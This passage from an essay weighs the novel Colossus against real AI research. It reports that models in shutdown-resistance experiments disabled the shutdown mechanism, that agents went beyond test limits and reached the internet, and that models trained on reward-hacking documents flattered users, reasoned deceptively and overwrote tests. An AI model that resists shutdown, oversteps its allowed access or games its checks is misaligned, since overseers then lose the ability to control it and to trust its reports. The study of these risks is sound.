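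These results are evidence for something like the first premise, because finishing the task often outweighed harm that the model could recognise. They also bear on the fourth, since the model went beyond the limits of the exercise. They don't bear on the second or third, because nobody was trying to disconnect the model. The model also behaved unlike Colossus, which threatens cities because it knows that the people in them are real and that their leaders will give in, so a reader who expected a cold tyrant would have looked for the wrong signs.

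In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran the experiments closest to the conditional claim, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave AI models a simple task on a computer that was about to shut them down. Several leading models of the time sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the task, even when told not to interfere with it. In some versions of the test, they did so in up to 97 per cent of runs. The models could see the shutdown coming and could easily prevent it, and stopping would have left the task unfinished.

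This supports the conditional claim much better than the novel does, and it suggests that the aim need not be grand, since a few sums were enough. But the rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, including how clearly they told the model to allow the shutdown and whether they mentioned self-preservation. The fourth premise therefore looks like a matter of degree, which designers can influence.

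### From incidents to a rate

For the likelihood claim, it is hard to choose the denominator. Nine runs in 43 is 21 per cent, but that rate is for one model in one permissive test. At Hugging Face, more than 90 per cent of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 that used the board were 6 per cent of them, and the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent.

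A very large denominator can instead make a risk look too small. After four other incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. But the scan looked for things like web addresses, and a transcript that contains one may not have given the model any opportunity to attack someone, so four in 9.2 million could understate the risk.

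The incidents are not entirely independent evidence either. Those four all came from tests built by the same partner, and a configuration error had connected the model to the internet while its instructions said it was in a simulation. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found their own way out, AISI had switched internet access on deliberately, and in other cases someone connected a model by accident. Martin said the incidents had a lack of monitoring in common.

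Even so, observations like these can change an estimate far more than a novel can. A reader might judge the whole record to be only twice as probable if the likelihood claim is true as if it is false. An estimate of 10 per cent would then rise to 18 per cent, and that increase is more than forty times the one that the existence of *Colossus* justified. Choosing the ratio takes judgement, because the shutdown experiments count for the claim and the agents that sacrificed their own runs count against it.

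### When the machine has read the story

Comparing real AI with the novel is also difficult because language models learn from text that includes science fiction, plot summaries and arguments about whether AI will rebel. If a model threatens someone to avoid being switched off, it may be following a pattern that Jones and other writers supplied, in which case its behaviour is not an independent check on their idea.

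Stories about AI in a model's training text could make its behaviour much weaker evidence for the idea that having an aim is enough by itself to make a capable machine resist. Suppose a model that had never encountered such stories would resist in a certain test with probability 0.6 if the idea is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. Seeing it resist would have a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise the probability that the idea is right from 10 per cent to 40. Now suppose the stories give the model a separate 25 per cent chance of resisting by imitation. The two probabilities of resisting become 0.7 and 0.325, the ratio drops to about 2.2, and seeing the model resist raises the probability that the idea is right from 10 per cent to only 19.

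Imitation weakens the evidence for Jones's reasoning, but it doesn't make the machine any safer. A system that copies Colossus and one that works out for itself why it should stay connected may both refuse to be switched off, and both count towards the likelihood claim. Novels could also make resistance more likely by giving systems something to imitate, whether or not the novels are good evidence.

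Researchers have begun to test whether portrayals of AI have this effect. For *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic made two sets of artificial documents, one describing Claude as a model that often cheats to get a high score and the other as a model that never does. The documents discussed cheating without demonstrating it. Models trained on the first set became more likely to flatter users and to reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Further standard training removed the most serious of these behaviours.

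In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues studied an earlier stage of training. They trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose bad actions noticeably more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad choices from 45 per cent to 9. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

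These experiments make it reasonable to think that what people write about AI affects how it behaves, but they don't show that *Colossus* does. The researchers added large numbers of documents written for the purpose, whereas one novel is a tiny part of a large model's training data. News reports and research papers about AI risk may also matter as much as fiction. And the 6.9-billion-parameter models are small by the standards of 2026.

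Imitation is a more plausible explanation for some of the observed behaviour than for the rest. In the shutdown experiments, wording that mentioned self-preservation affected how often models resisted, and such wording could easily call up a familiar plot. The agents at Hugging Face spent days trying to fool an imaginary scorer, an uncommon scene in science fiction. Imitation may not explain their teamwork either, since one researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the rest of their behaviour.
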